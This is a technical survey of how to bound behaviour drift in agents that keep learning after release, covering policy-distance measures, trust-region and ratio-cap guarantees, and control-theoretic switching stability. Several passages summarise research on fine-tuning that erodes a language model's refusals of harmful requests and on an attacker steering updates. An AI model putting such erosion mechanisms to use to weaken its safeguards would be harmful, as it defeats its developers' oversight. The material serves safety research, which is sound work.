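# Bounding behaviour drift of learning agents under slow policy change

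## Policies, behaviour and what it means for change to be slow

A learning agent uses feedback on its actions to revise how it acts. Its policy is the rule, fixed or random, by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Its behaviour is the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces in a given environment. Most developers train a policy, test it and freeze it before release. If the agent keeps learning, each update slightly changes the policy that passed the tests. Behaviour drift is change in behaviour, relative to a stated reference, that builds up over time or over many updates. Bounding drift means proving, computing or checking at run time that the accumulated change keeps the agent within the limits in which its developers first showed it to be safe.

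Agents of this kind already run at scale. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model and collect the data for the next update. A system that kept up this pace for a year would produce more than 4,000 policies. Their other commercial case is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders began to learn from live matches in 2021. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive trials before the global release. Such trials test only the policies that the learner produces while they run, so a policy produced a thousand updates later needs a separate argument.

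### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step t, the environment is in a state x(t), the agent observes it, and the policy picks an action u(t). The next state depends on the current state, the action and a disturbance w(t), meaning any influence the agent does not choose. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write this as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)) in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, usually write the same loop as a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

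Behdin and colleagues separate the policy from the learning rule, which maps the agent's whole history to its next policy. A safety argument for a frozen agent has to cover only one policy, but one for a learning agent has to cover every policy the learning rule might output and the order in which they might appear.

The safe region is the set of states that the specification allows, such as the lane for a self-driving car. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, start from the unsafe states instead. They call an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and a policy safe if its most probable action is never unsafe. This definition suits an agent that always takes its most probable action. But an agent that samples from its policy, as many do while they learn, could meet the definition and still pick an unsafe action 40% of the time.

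The running example is small enough to work by hand:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with u(t) = −k x(t).

The disturbance is at most 0.1 in size, and the safe region runs from −1 to 1. For example, x could be a car's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, u a steering correction and w the wind. The policy consists of a single number, the gain k. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) studies the general family, in which the state has many dimensions and the gain is a matrix.

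Putting the policy into the equation gives x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) + w(t). For a fixed k between 0 and 1, each step shrinks the distance from zero by the factor 1 − k and then adds at most 0.1. These effects balance at a distance of 0.1/k, so the state settles into the band within 0.1/k of zero. A state that starts in this band never leaves it, so the band is an invariant set. At k = 0.5, the band extends 0.2 on either side of zero, far inside the safe region.

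### Three things that go by the name of drift

The policy may change through learning, and this is the main subject here. In the example, k moves.

The environment may change while the policy stays the same, as when the wind picks up or the tyres wear. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of such change. The agent's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when recommendations shift what users like. Outside conditions can change, people can revise the goal, and situations can arise that training never covered. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) also distinguishes "virtual" from "real" drift. In virtual drift, the learner sees different things because it acts differently, but the best action in any given circumstance stays the same. In real drift, the same observation comes to require a different action. Experiments in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary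 MDPs* (2020) suggest that slow environmental change can be more deceptive than fast change, because algorithms that assume a fixed environment become more likely to deploy unsafe policies.

Finally, a fixed language model may behave differently as a session grows longer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the state of a long coding session at 12 points, put the same unrelated questions to each copy, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of equal length. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner. The shift was often present at the first point they measured, so "drift" is slightly misleading. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports only slight drift in coding conversations and much more in therapy-like and philosophical ones. It tracked internal activations in simulated conversations, while Ding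 and colleagues scored written answers, which may account for the difference.

In both studies the model's weights stayed fixed, so the policy, as a function of its whole input, did not change. No limit on policy change can therefore bound the drift in either study. Finding this kind of drift calls for statistical detection.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The easiest measure to compute is the distance between the old parameters and the new ones, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a policy can either brake or coast, and brakes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the probability of braking from 0.50 to 0.73, while moving θ from 5 to 6 raises it from 0.993 to 0.998. The parameter distance is 1 both times, but the probability changes about 55 times as much in the first case.

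Large networks show the same effect. In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) pushed a trained robot policy's parameters in the direction given by a learned value estimate. A push of 0.01% of the parameters' overall size halved the success rate, although a successful training run ended hundreds of times further from the original parameters. Random pushes had to be about a hundred times larger to change the actions by the same amount.

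Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities. If a policy's probability of braking rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the total variation between the old and new policies is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Total variation is also the probability that the two policies choose different actions when their random draws are arranged to agree as often as possible, so in this example they can agree nine times in ten.

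The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum, over actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of old to new probability, weighted by the old probability. For the same change it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204. Exchanging old and new gives 0.0201, so KL is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. It is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old one sometimes took. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence. Here the two values are 0.0100 and 0.0102, so the bound is nearly tight.

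For small updates, KL divergence grows with the square of the update's size. With two actions, moving the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a KL divergence of 0.0050, about a quarter of the 0.0204 from moving it to 0.60. *LoGRA* (2026) uses this rule to keep updates within a KL limit. If a proposed update has four times the allowed KL, the algorithm halves the update.

Some algorithms limit policy change by checking only the ratio of new to old probability for the action the agent took. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If an action's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within a typical limit of 20%, even though the probability has changed by 0.19. If an action's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100,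 which exceeds the limit, even though the probability has changed by only about 0.01.

That argument is sound for stable training, but its conclusion can reverse when the concern is safety. Suppose the rare action is catastrophic. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of taking it at least once rises from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the total variation at each choice is tiny. How small the total variation must be to be reassuring depends on the number of steps and the harm that a single action can do.

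A policy has a separate set of action probabilities in every state, so one can measure its change as either the largest change over all states or the average over the states that the agent visits. Averages are much easier to estimate, but they can hide a large change in a state that the agent rarely reaches.

In the running example, the sensible measure of policy change is the change in the action itself. Lowering the gain k by 0.01 changes the steering correction by at most 0.01 anywhere in the safe region. Total variation and KL don't suit this example because the policy is deterministic. The policies for two different gains have a total variation of 1 at every state except zero, however close the gains are.

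### Two senses of slow

A policy can change slowly in the sense that each step or update is small. The limit on that step is the variation budget. Li and colleagues use the term "policy variation budget" for a cap on the distance between one policy and the next. Change can also be slow in the sense that the policy never gets far from where it started, however many updates it goes through. The limit on that distance is the total budget. (In the literature on changing environments the vocabulary differs. The "variation budget" of Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, caps the sum of all changes in the environment's average rewards, and the environment may spend it evenly or in one burst.)

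Suppose that gentler steering earns more reward, and that learning lowers k from 0.5 by 0.01 per update.

| Updates | Gain k | State settles within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 41 | 0.09 | 1.11 |

Every update stays within a variation budget of 0.01. Update 40 reaches the last safe gain, and update 41 crosses it. Update 41 is an ordinary change to the policy, but it widens the band by 0.11, nearly as much as the first twenty updates together. A total budget of 0.4 would have stopped the learner before update 41.

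A variation budget implies a total budget if the number of updates is limited, since N updates of size at most δ add up to at most Nδ. This bound is often too loose to help. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, show that N updates with a KL divergence of at most κ each add up to a total variation of at most N√(κ/2). With κ = 0.0002, each update moves the policy by at most 0.01, and after 100 updates the bound is 1, which any two policies satisfy. Their bound also holds only for histories on which the KL limit holds, so measuring KL only on the histories seen in training gives no bound for the others.

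Tang and colleagues measured both kinds of slowness in the same robot experiment. They compared plain training, training with a cap on how much actions could change per episode, and training with an anchor, which is a penalty that pulls the policy towards demonstrated actions.

| Training | Length of path | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | about 1,400 | 3.3 |
| Cap on each update | 80 | 2.3 |
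| Anchor | about 430 | 1.1 |

The cap removed most of the policy's wandering but did little to keep it near its starting point. This suited the designers, who wanted the robot to improve beyond its demonstrations, but it would make the cap a poor safety limit. The cap would also be a poor safety limit because it applies only to the policy that training carries from one episode to the next, and the version that acts and learns within an episode is uncapped.

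An anchor is a soft total budget, because a strong enough reward can overcome the penalty. Anisimov and colleagues impose a hard budget. They compute a box around the original parameters in which every policy meets their safety definition, and clip the parameters back into the box after each update.

How much a given distance from the original policy matters is partly an empirical question. *RL's Razor* (2025) concludes that the KL divergence from the original policy governs how much a language model forgets when it learns a new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a weaker link. It reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the loss of performance on other tasks, and in some cases a larger KL did not mean more forgetting. KL from the original policy therefore seems to be a useful warning sign but a weak basis for a guarantee, unless a proof connects it to behaviour.

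### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is that the state never leaves the safe region under any allowed disturbance. A weaker guarantee is that it leaves with probability at most ε over a stated period. An even weaker guarantee is that the expected total penalty for unsafe states stays below a threshold.

The strength of a probabilistic safety guarantee depends on the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level of safety per step, so each step must satisfy the constraint with probability at least p. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the entire run to stay in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε. If each step is safe with probability 0.99 and failures are independent, a run of 100 steps is safe throughout with probability of about 37%.

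An average can also hide how many runs leave the safe region. Suppose that under one policy every run spends one step outside, and that under another 99 runs in 100 stay inside while the other spends 100 steps outside. Both policies average one unsafe step per run, but the chance of leaving is 100% under the first and 1% under the second. Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving, but that the two are not equivalent. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε, then the chance of having any is also at most ε, but limiting that chance to ε does not guarantee that the expected number is at most ε.

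Learning adds a second source of randomness. The main safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with high probability for all the policies the learner selects, but the guarantee for each policy is only on average, so a single run may exceed the limit. Confidence can also fall as updates accumulate. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, a chance δ of failure per update becomes a chance of up to Kδ over K updates, so a one-in-a-thousand chance per update becomes at most one in ten over a hundred updates.

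At update 41 of the running example, k = 0.09 and the strongest guarantee is false, because a wind that pushes the same way at full strength for 25 steps carries the state from 0 to 1.006, outside the safe region. Weaker guarantees can still hold if the wind is random, independent from step to step and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The state then typically strays about 0.14 from zero, and the chance of finding it outside the safe region at any given step is below one in ten billion. Over a million steps, the chance of leaving is still below one in 10,000. If learning continues, k reaches zero at the fiftieth update, the steering stops correcting, and the state wanders and eventually leaves the safe region.

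## How far behaviour can move when the policy moves a little

In the running example, fifty small updates were enough to switch off the steering. A developer who limits the size of each update would like a guarantee that if the policy moves by a given amount, the chance of leaving the safe region rises by at most a corresponding amount. Such guarantees can be derived without a model of the environment, but most are too weak to rely on alone, for reasons that the derivation makes clear.

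### From one decision to a whole episode

If the KL divergence between an old policy and a new one is at most κ in every state, then by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between them is at most √(κ/2) in every state. For κ = 0.0002, this bound is 0.01.

We can run two copies of the agent, one under each policy, from the same starting state and against the same disturbances, and arrange their random draws so that they choose the same action as often as possible. The copies stay in the same state until they first choose different actions. This happens with probability at most 0.01 at each step, so the chance that it happens within T steps is at most 0.01 × T. If it never happens, either both copies leave the safe region or neither does. The chance of leaving therefore differs between the two policies by at most 0.01 × T, or T√(κ/2) in general. For an episode of 50 steps this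 is 0.5, so the bound allows one tiny update to raise the risk from 1% to 51%.

Adding the KL divergences across steps before converting to total variation gives a tighter bound. The KL divergence between two policies' whole episodes is the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. Over fifty steps, the KL adds up to at most 0.01, and applying Pinsker's inequality once to the whole episode gives √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.07 instead of 0.5. In general, for T steps with a KL of at most κ each, the bound is √(Tκ/2), which grows only with the square root of the episode's length.

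Both versions assume that a single different action could lead to anything. In many real systems, its effect is limited. In the steering example, suppose the two policies' corrections differ by at most η in any state. Each step multiplies the gap between the copies by 1 − k and adds at most η, so the gap never exceeds η/k. With k = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the copies stay within 0.02 of each other however long they run. This result relies on the equation of motion, whereas the total-variation bound uses no information about the environment and so has to hold even where one wrong action can't be undone.

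### Adding up over updates

The KL divergence from start to finish can exceed the sum of the KL divergences of the individual updates. For example, two updates with a KL of about 0.005 each can take the probability of braking from 0.50 to 0.60, a KL of 0.020 from start to finish. Total variation from start to finish is never more than the sum of the steps, so Zou and Donz could add up the steps to get the bound from the previous section. That bound excludes nothing after 100 updates with a KL of 0.0002 each.

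The bound is close to the drift that can actually occur. Near a probability of 0.5, an update with a KL of 0.0002 moves the probability of braking by 0.01. If 100 such updates all push the same way, they can raise it from about 8% to about 92%, a total variation of 0.84. An agent can therefore reverse its policy while staying within this variation budget. Updates in random directions would mostly cancel and typically move the probability by only about 0.1. But learning is not random, and a reward for gentler steering pushes the same way every time, as would an attacker who directs the updates.

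The bound becomes vacuous sooner when it covers whole episodes. With 50 steps per episode, each update adds 0.07 to it, so this happens after 15 updates, or about a day at Cursor Tab's update rate.

The learner can stop the sum from growing by measuring its distance from the original policy throughout, or by measuring its safety again before each update and restarting the sum.

### Constrained policy optimization

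*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known bound that starts afresh. Each step can have a cost, for example 1 for every step outside the safe region. A cost t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, these weights add up to 100, so the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. J(π) is the expected discounted total cost of a policy π, and the designer sets a limit d on it.

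The algorithm cannot try out every candidate policy, so it estimates their costs from data that the current policy collected. For this it uses the cost advantage A(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and following the current policy afterwards. An exact identity links the costs of the current policy π and a new policy π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = (average of A over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there) / (1 − γ).

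The data include only states that π visits, so the algorithm averages over those instead of the states the new policy would visit. The resulting error depends on the total variation distance between the two policies.

Each update picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to two conditions: its estimated cost is at most d, and its average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The policies that meet the KL condition form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

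J(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The factor √(2δ) comes from Pinsker's inequality. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over time, and the other from the growing difference between the states the two policies visit.

The excess is measured from d rather than from the previous policy's cost, so the bound is the same after a thousand updates as after one.

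The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier of ε is √0.02 × 0.99 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400. If each unsafe step counts as 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once ε passes 0.07. Reducing the multiplier to 1 would require δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is only 13, but the agent's effective horizon is then just ten steps.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps strictly to the limit by penalizing any change in the policy. They set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice. They call their general bounds tight, but only in the sense that every term is zero when the two policies are identical.

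Two extensions from 2026 change other parts of the method. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, whereas the original method limits the average cost. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability using only the mean and variance of the cost. To guarantee a probability of at most 5%, the mean must be at least 4.4 standard deviations below the threshold. If costs were normally distributed, 1.6 would be enough. With a threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 3, Cantelli's inequality requires an average cost below 12.

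That is a better target for safety, and in their three test environments no other method kept to the limit as reliably. But their worst-case bound contains the same factor √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², so the 1,400 remains. Like the original, it leaves out errors in estimating costs from a finite number of runs. It also covers only ordinary updates, not the recovery steps the algorithm takes when no policy in the trust region meets the constraints.

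*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) aims to bring an agent back within its cost limit faster. A common way to enforce such a limit is a penalty whose weight grows while the agent exceeds it. The weight lags behind the violation, so the learner overshoots and oscillates. CSPO adds a correction based on the shortest step back to the limit, whose length is the excess cost divided by how steeply cost changes with the parameters. For an excess of 2, a steepness of 4 gives a step of 0.5, and a steepness of 0.5 gives a step of 4. In navigation and locomotion tests, CSPO restored safety sooner than comparable methods. The correction acts only once the cost is over the limit, so it shortens violations but doesn't prevent the first one.

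### Capping the ratio of action probabilities

A cap on probability ratios is stricter than a cap on total variation. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts from a base policy whose risk of an unsafe episode is at most ε_base. It requires that, in every state, the new policy is at most α times as likely as the base policy to take any given action. Over an episode of T steps, the new policy's risk is then at most ε_base × α^T.

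The probability of an episode is the product of the environment's probabilities, which are the same for both policies, and T action probabilities, each of which grows by a factor of at most α. So no episode becomes more than α^T times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the unsafe episodes shows that the same bound holds for the total probability of an unsafe episode.

Under this cap, impossible actions stay impossible, because α times zero is zero. A total variation limit of 0.01 would let such an action occur once in every hundred steps. For the rare catastrophic action in the previous section, a ratio cap of 1.1 would have held the probability to 0.00011 instead of 0.01.

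The drawback is that the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Over 50 steps, a cap of 1.1 multiplies the risk bound by 1.1^50 ≈ 117. A base risk of 0.001 then gives a bound of 0.12, and a base risk of 0.009 gives a bound above 1. Over 100 steps, the multiplier is almost 14,000.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave ε_base = 0.009. To keep T small, they let the robot choose actions only a tenth as often and cut the longest episode from 100 steps to 21. The guaranteed bound still reached 1 at α ≈ 1.25. The risk bounds they computed afterwards, from 1,000 test runs at each setting, stayed near 0.025 over the same range. That figure is partly due to the smaller sample, since at the confidence level they used for the base policy, even 1,000 runs without a failure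 would give a bound of about 0.016.

The useful range was narrow. At α = 1.12 the guaranteed risk was 0.1, already high, and the robot reached the goal only 2% faster. Far beyond that range, at α = 100, a policy trained under the cap took about 14% fewer steps than the base policy, and its measured risk bound was still about 0.025. Another policy had first learned to drive straight at the goal, and Cloete and colleagues adjusted it to fit the same cap only afterwards. On average, its path went through the hazard.

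The cap is always relative to the base policy, so it limits the total change however many updates there are. If it were relative to the previous policy, the changes would compound, and 100 updates, each capped at a ratio of 1.01, could make an action 2.7 times as likely. The method also needs a base policy with some randomness, since a deterministic one leaves no room for change under any cap. Anisimov and colleagues object that the guarantee becomes empty over long episodes, and place hard limits on the parameters instead.

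### Distance and behaviour in fine-tuned language models

All of these bounds describe the worst case, so policy distance could still be a good gauge of how much behaviour changes in practice. Language models offer the most evidence on this. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a new task, and researchers can then check whether it has lost old abilities or stopped refusing harmful requests.

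*RL's Razor* makes the strongest case for KL. Its experiments trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, under dozens of settings. Some runs used reinforcement learning and others supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. Six standard benchmarks measured forgetting. The KL divergence from the original model, taken on prompts from the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, which was cheap enough to train to completion, the figure was 96%, and other measures did worse:

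| Measure of change in the small network | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL, weighted by the original policy | 96% |
| KL, weighted by the new policy | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Weight change, scaled by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

A further test suggests that KL contributes to forgetting rather than just accompanying it. The small network's task had many correct sets of labels, and the experimenters used supervised learning to train it on the set closest in KL to the original network's outputs. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

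Other studies find a looser link between KL and forgetting. The correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* accounts for about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on a biomedical one. Each comparison had only six data points, so that reversal could be due to chance.

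The most serious counterexample comes from Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*. They used reinforcement learning to train models of three sizes that handle both images and text. They trained the models on one new task at a time, then tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. After training on medical images, the smallest model scored 99.8% on its new task, but its score on an object-counting test fell by 67%. The average over all ten benchmarks hardly changed because science and reasoning scores rose. A KL penalty on the training prompts helped, but in the worst case the score on one benchmark still fell by 36%.

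Prior exposure to the new task may explain why reinforcement learning caused so little forgetting in one study and so much in the other. Both small-network experiments taught a network to tell odd digits from even ones and checked whether it could still recognise clothing. In *RL's Razor* the network had already seen some of the digit task before fine-tuning. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues it had seen only clothing, and its accuracy on clothing fell from 89% to 17%. They suspect that the language tasks in the more optimistic studies were also familiar from pretraining. Their results on four text-only models fit this, since those models forgot far less than the ones that handle images.

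Restraining the weights also gave little control over behaviour in the same small network. Kumar and colleagues tried twelve ways of restraining how the weights moved, and the best left accuracy on clothing pictures at about 50%. Penalising changes in the network's outputs kept it at 86%. The result was almost the same whether they measured those outputs on real pictures of clothing or on random inputs.

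The choice of prompts on which to measure the distance therefore matters. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that a model's loss of safe behaviour equals its average KL divergence from the original model on the prompts that test safety. The proof assumes that the original model's answers to those prompts are already ideal. KL on the new task's prompts, the quantity used in *RL's Razor*, can stand in for this measure only if the two happen to change together.

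In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmful requests never succeeded against a safety-trained model before fine-tuning, but succeeded 83% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless examples. Leaving out the examples whose training signal conflicted most with safety lowered the success rate only to 54%. By contrast, *DataShield* (2026) fine-tuned models on the harmless examples it rated least risky, and their KL divergence on harmful requests stayed minimal. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that keeping KL divergence low on old data prevents forgetting better than training on that data again.

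Kumar and colleagues penalise changes in output on a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and show that for small changes the drift in any other ability is at most a coefficient times the drift on the anchors. If training can alter the ability without altering the outputs on the anchors, the coefficient is infinite and the drift on the anchors puts no limit on the drift in that ability. Random sequences of tokens made surprisingly good anchors. With them, no benchmark score fell by more than 9.1% in any of the nine combinations of task and model size.

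Springer and colleagues also analyse how quickly fine-tuning can make a model less safe. In their account, safe behaviour depends on a few sensitive directions in the model's parameter space. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task at first moves the parameters almost at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the new task's training loss bends the path towards them. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows with the square of training time, and safety degrades with the square of that movement, so early in training, doubling the time multiplies the degradation by 16. A developer who checks the model after the first few updates could therefore see almost no degradation.

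The evidence for this mechanism is partial. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and gave each version 520 harmful requests. Every fine-tuned version answered more harmfully than its original. A score for how far the weights had moved in the sensitive directions separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. The score failed for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. These experiments tested whether sensitive directions exist and predict harm, but did not test the fourth-power growth.

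### What an average hides

A trust region limits the average KL over the states that the agent visits, which can stay small even if the policy completely reverses its behaviour in a rare state. Suppose a car meets ice on one step in 1,000. On ice, the old policy coasts once in 22,000 times and otherwise brakes, and the new policy swaps these probabilities. The two policies are identical everywhere else. The KL on ice is ln 22,000 ≈ 10, so the average KL is about 10/1,000 = 0.01, which is the trust-region limit from the earlier calculation.

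The cost estimate is unlikely to reveal this either. Under the old policy, the car coasts on ice about once in 22 million steps, so the data will almost certainly contain no example of it. The theorem by Achiam and colleagues still holds, because ε is defined by the worst state. But nobody can estimate ε from a sample that misses that state, and if coasting on ice has a high cost, ε is large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

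Language models also have rare states, some of which are positions within an answer. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared the responses of models fine-tuned on telecommunications data to harmful requests with those of the versions from before safety training. The two differed strongly in the first few tokens and then quickly became alike, so the remaining safety training affected only those early tokens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion. If the first five tokens of a 500-token answer decide whether the model refuses, averaging the KL over the whole answer shrinks any change in those tokens a hundredfold.

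For test scores, Kumar and colleagues propose reporting the average change over the k benchmarks that lost most, for every k from 1 to the total number of benchmarks. At k = 1 this is the largest drop on any benchmark, and at the largest k it is the usual average. One could do the same for the change in behaviour at each state, but only for states that someone has tested.

States that the current policy never visits have no weight in the average, so an update can change the policy there by any amount without using up any of the trust region. This may do no harm for the next few episodes, because the agent still doesn't go there. Later updates or an unusual disturbance can bring it to those states, where nobody has compared its policy with the original.

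## Why a sequence of safe policies can be unsafe, and how slow change prevents it

The bounds on cost and risk so far compare two policies that each run for a whole episode. An agent that learns while it operates may replace a policy after a few steps, so the new policy starts in a state that earlier policies produced. Switching like this can be dangerous even if every policy is safe by itself.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the agent sets the next value of both, apart from a disturbance: x(t+1) = u(t) + w(t). It has two policies, u = A₁x and u = A₂x, with

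A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

The first policy turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0), and the second turns it into (0, 2x₁). Without disturbances, either policy on its own brings every state to zero in two steps. But if the agent alternates between them, starting from (0, 1), it visits (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16). The state doubles in size at each step, so after twenty steps it is about a million times its original size.

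Now add a disturbance of at most 0.1 in each coordinate, and let the safe region run from −1 to 1 in each.

| How the agent uses the policies | Furthest a coordinate can get from zero |
|---|---|
| One policy throughout | 0.3 |
| Switch every two steps | 0.7 |
| Switch every step | No limit (1.5 after four steps) |

The first policy can leave a large x₁, which it would erase at its next step. If the second policy takes over before that step, it doubles x₁ and moves it into x₂. The current state depends on past policies, so testing the current policy alone cannot show that the system is safe. Holding each policy for two steps gives it time to erase what it left behind.

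The state in the steering example cannot grow this way because it is a single number. Each step multiplies it by 1 − k, which is between 0 and 1, so it always shrinks.

Moving gradually from one policy to the other may not help if the route passes through unsafe policies. On the straight line between the two matrices, the policies are (1 − s)A₁ + sA₂, with s rising from 0 to 1. The halfway policy swaps the two coordinates without shrinking them, so a steady push of 0.1 carries the state out of the safe region in 11 steps. Every policy with s between ¼ and ¾ is unsafe when held fixed. A detour that shrinks A₁ to zero, holds the zero policy for one step, and then grows A₂ from zero keeps every coordinate within 0.3 of zero. The theorems on slow change require every policy along the way to be safe.

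### Slowly varying linear systems

Control theorists have studied this problem for decades. Around 1970, Charles Desoer showed that a changing linear system is stable if every matrix in the sequence is stable by a common margin and consecutive matrices differ by little enough. A theorem that Kreisselmeier introduced in 1986 also allows occasional large changes. Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, use a version of it for systems of the form x(t+1) = (A(t) + Δ(t)) x(t), where A(t) is the intended effect of the current policy and Δ(t) is an error. It has three main conditions:

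- Each A(t), if held fixed, would shrink every state at a common exponential rate, up to a constant factor.
- Over any n consecutive steps, the changes in A add up to at most α√n, for some constant α.
- The errors Δ may be large for a while, but their long-run average size must be below a threshold.

The state then shrinks exponentially, though possibly more slowly than under any fixed A(t).

The second condition requires the average change per step to fall towards zero. A single change can still be as large as α, and the total can grow forever, so the condition differs from both a variation budget and a total budget. Alternating the two matrices violates it because the total change grows in proportion to n. Switching every two steps also violates it, but that schedule is safe, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

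Fisher and Annaswamy apply the theorem to an agent that controls an unknown linear system. A fast loop adjusts the agent's estimates at every step, and a slow loop occasionally redesigns the agent's target behaviour. Each redesign can be a large jump, so they make the intervals between redesigns grow at least linearly. If the first interval lasts one step, the second two and so on, 100 intervals take 5,050 steps and 200 take 20,100. The number of jumps then grows with the square root of time, which satisfies the second condition. The effects of the fast loop's estimation errors are included in Δ.

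In the simulations, some methods started with a controller that did not stabilise the system. They performed poorly at first but eventually recovered, whereas the two-loop agent quickly brought the system under control. The guarantee is about stability, however. At any given time the state is moderate with high probability, but it is not certain to stay within any fixed limit, because the random disturbances in the model need not have a maximum size.

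Stability does not guarantee safety, even when disturbances are bounded. If the safe region in the two-matrix example ran only from −0.5 to 0.5, switching every two steps would be stable but unsafe.

### Sequential strong stability

Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues (2018), in *Online Linear Quadratic Control*, give a condition that a designer can check from one policy to the next. A policy K makes the state evolve by the matrix A + BK, where A describes how the system moves by itself and B how actions affect it. They call the policy strongly stable if

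A + BK = H L H⁻¹, where L has norm at most 1 − γ,

and H and its inverse are not too large. The matrix H acts as a ruler. If one measures a state x by the length of H⁻¹x, every step shrinks it by a factor of at least 1 − γ, even if its ordinary length grows for a while first.

Different policies may need different rulers, and switching rulers can make the same state look larger. A sequence of policies is strongly stable if each policy shrinks the state to at most 1 − γ times its size per step, measured with that policy's ruler, and each switch increases the measured size by a factor of at most 1 + γ/2. Since (1 − γ)(1 + γ/2) is less than 1 − γ/2, the measured size still shrinks at every step, whatever the order of the policies.

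In the two-matrix example, a suitable ruler for the first policy divides x₁ by 8 and leaves x₂ alone. Measured this way, the policy shrinks every state to at most a quarter of its size at each step. The second policy's ruler divides x₂ by 8 instead. The state (8, 0) has size 1 on the first ruler and size 8 on the second, so a switch can multiply the measured size by 8, far above the permitted 1.375. If the policies alternate at every step, the factor is 8 × ¼ = 2 per step, which is exactly the growth that occurs. If each policy runs for two steps, the factor over those two steps is 8 × ¼ × ¼ = ½, so the state shrinks.

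Cohen and colleagues also bound how far the system can lag behind its changing policies. Each policy has a steady state, the spread of states that would result if it ran for ever. If the covariance of this spread (its variance, when the state is a single number) changes by at most η per step, the actual covariance ends up within 2κ²η/γ of the current policy's steady-state value. Here κ limits how much the rulers can distort lengths, and it equals 1 when the state is a single number.

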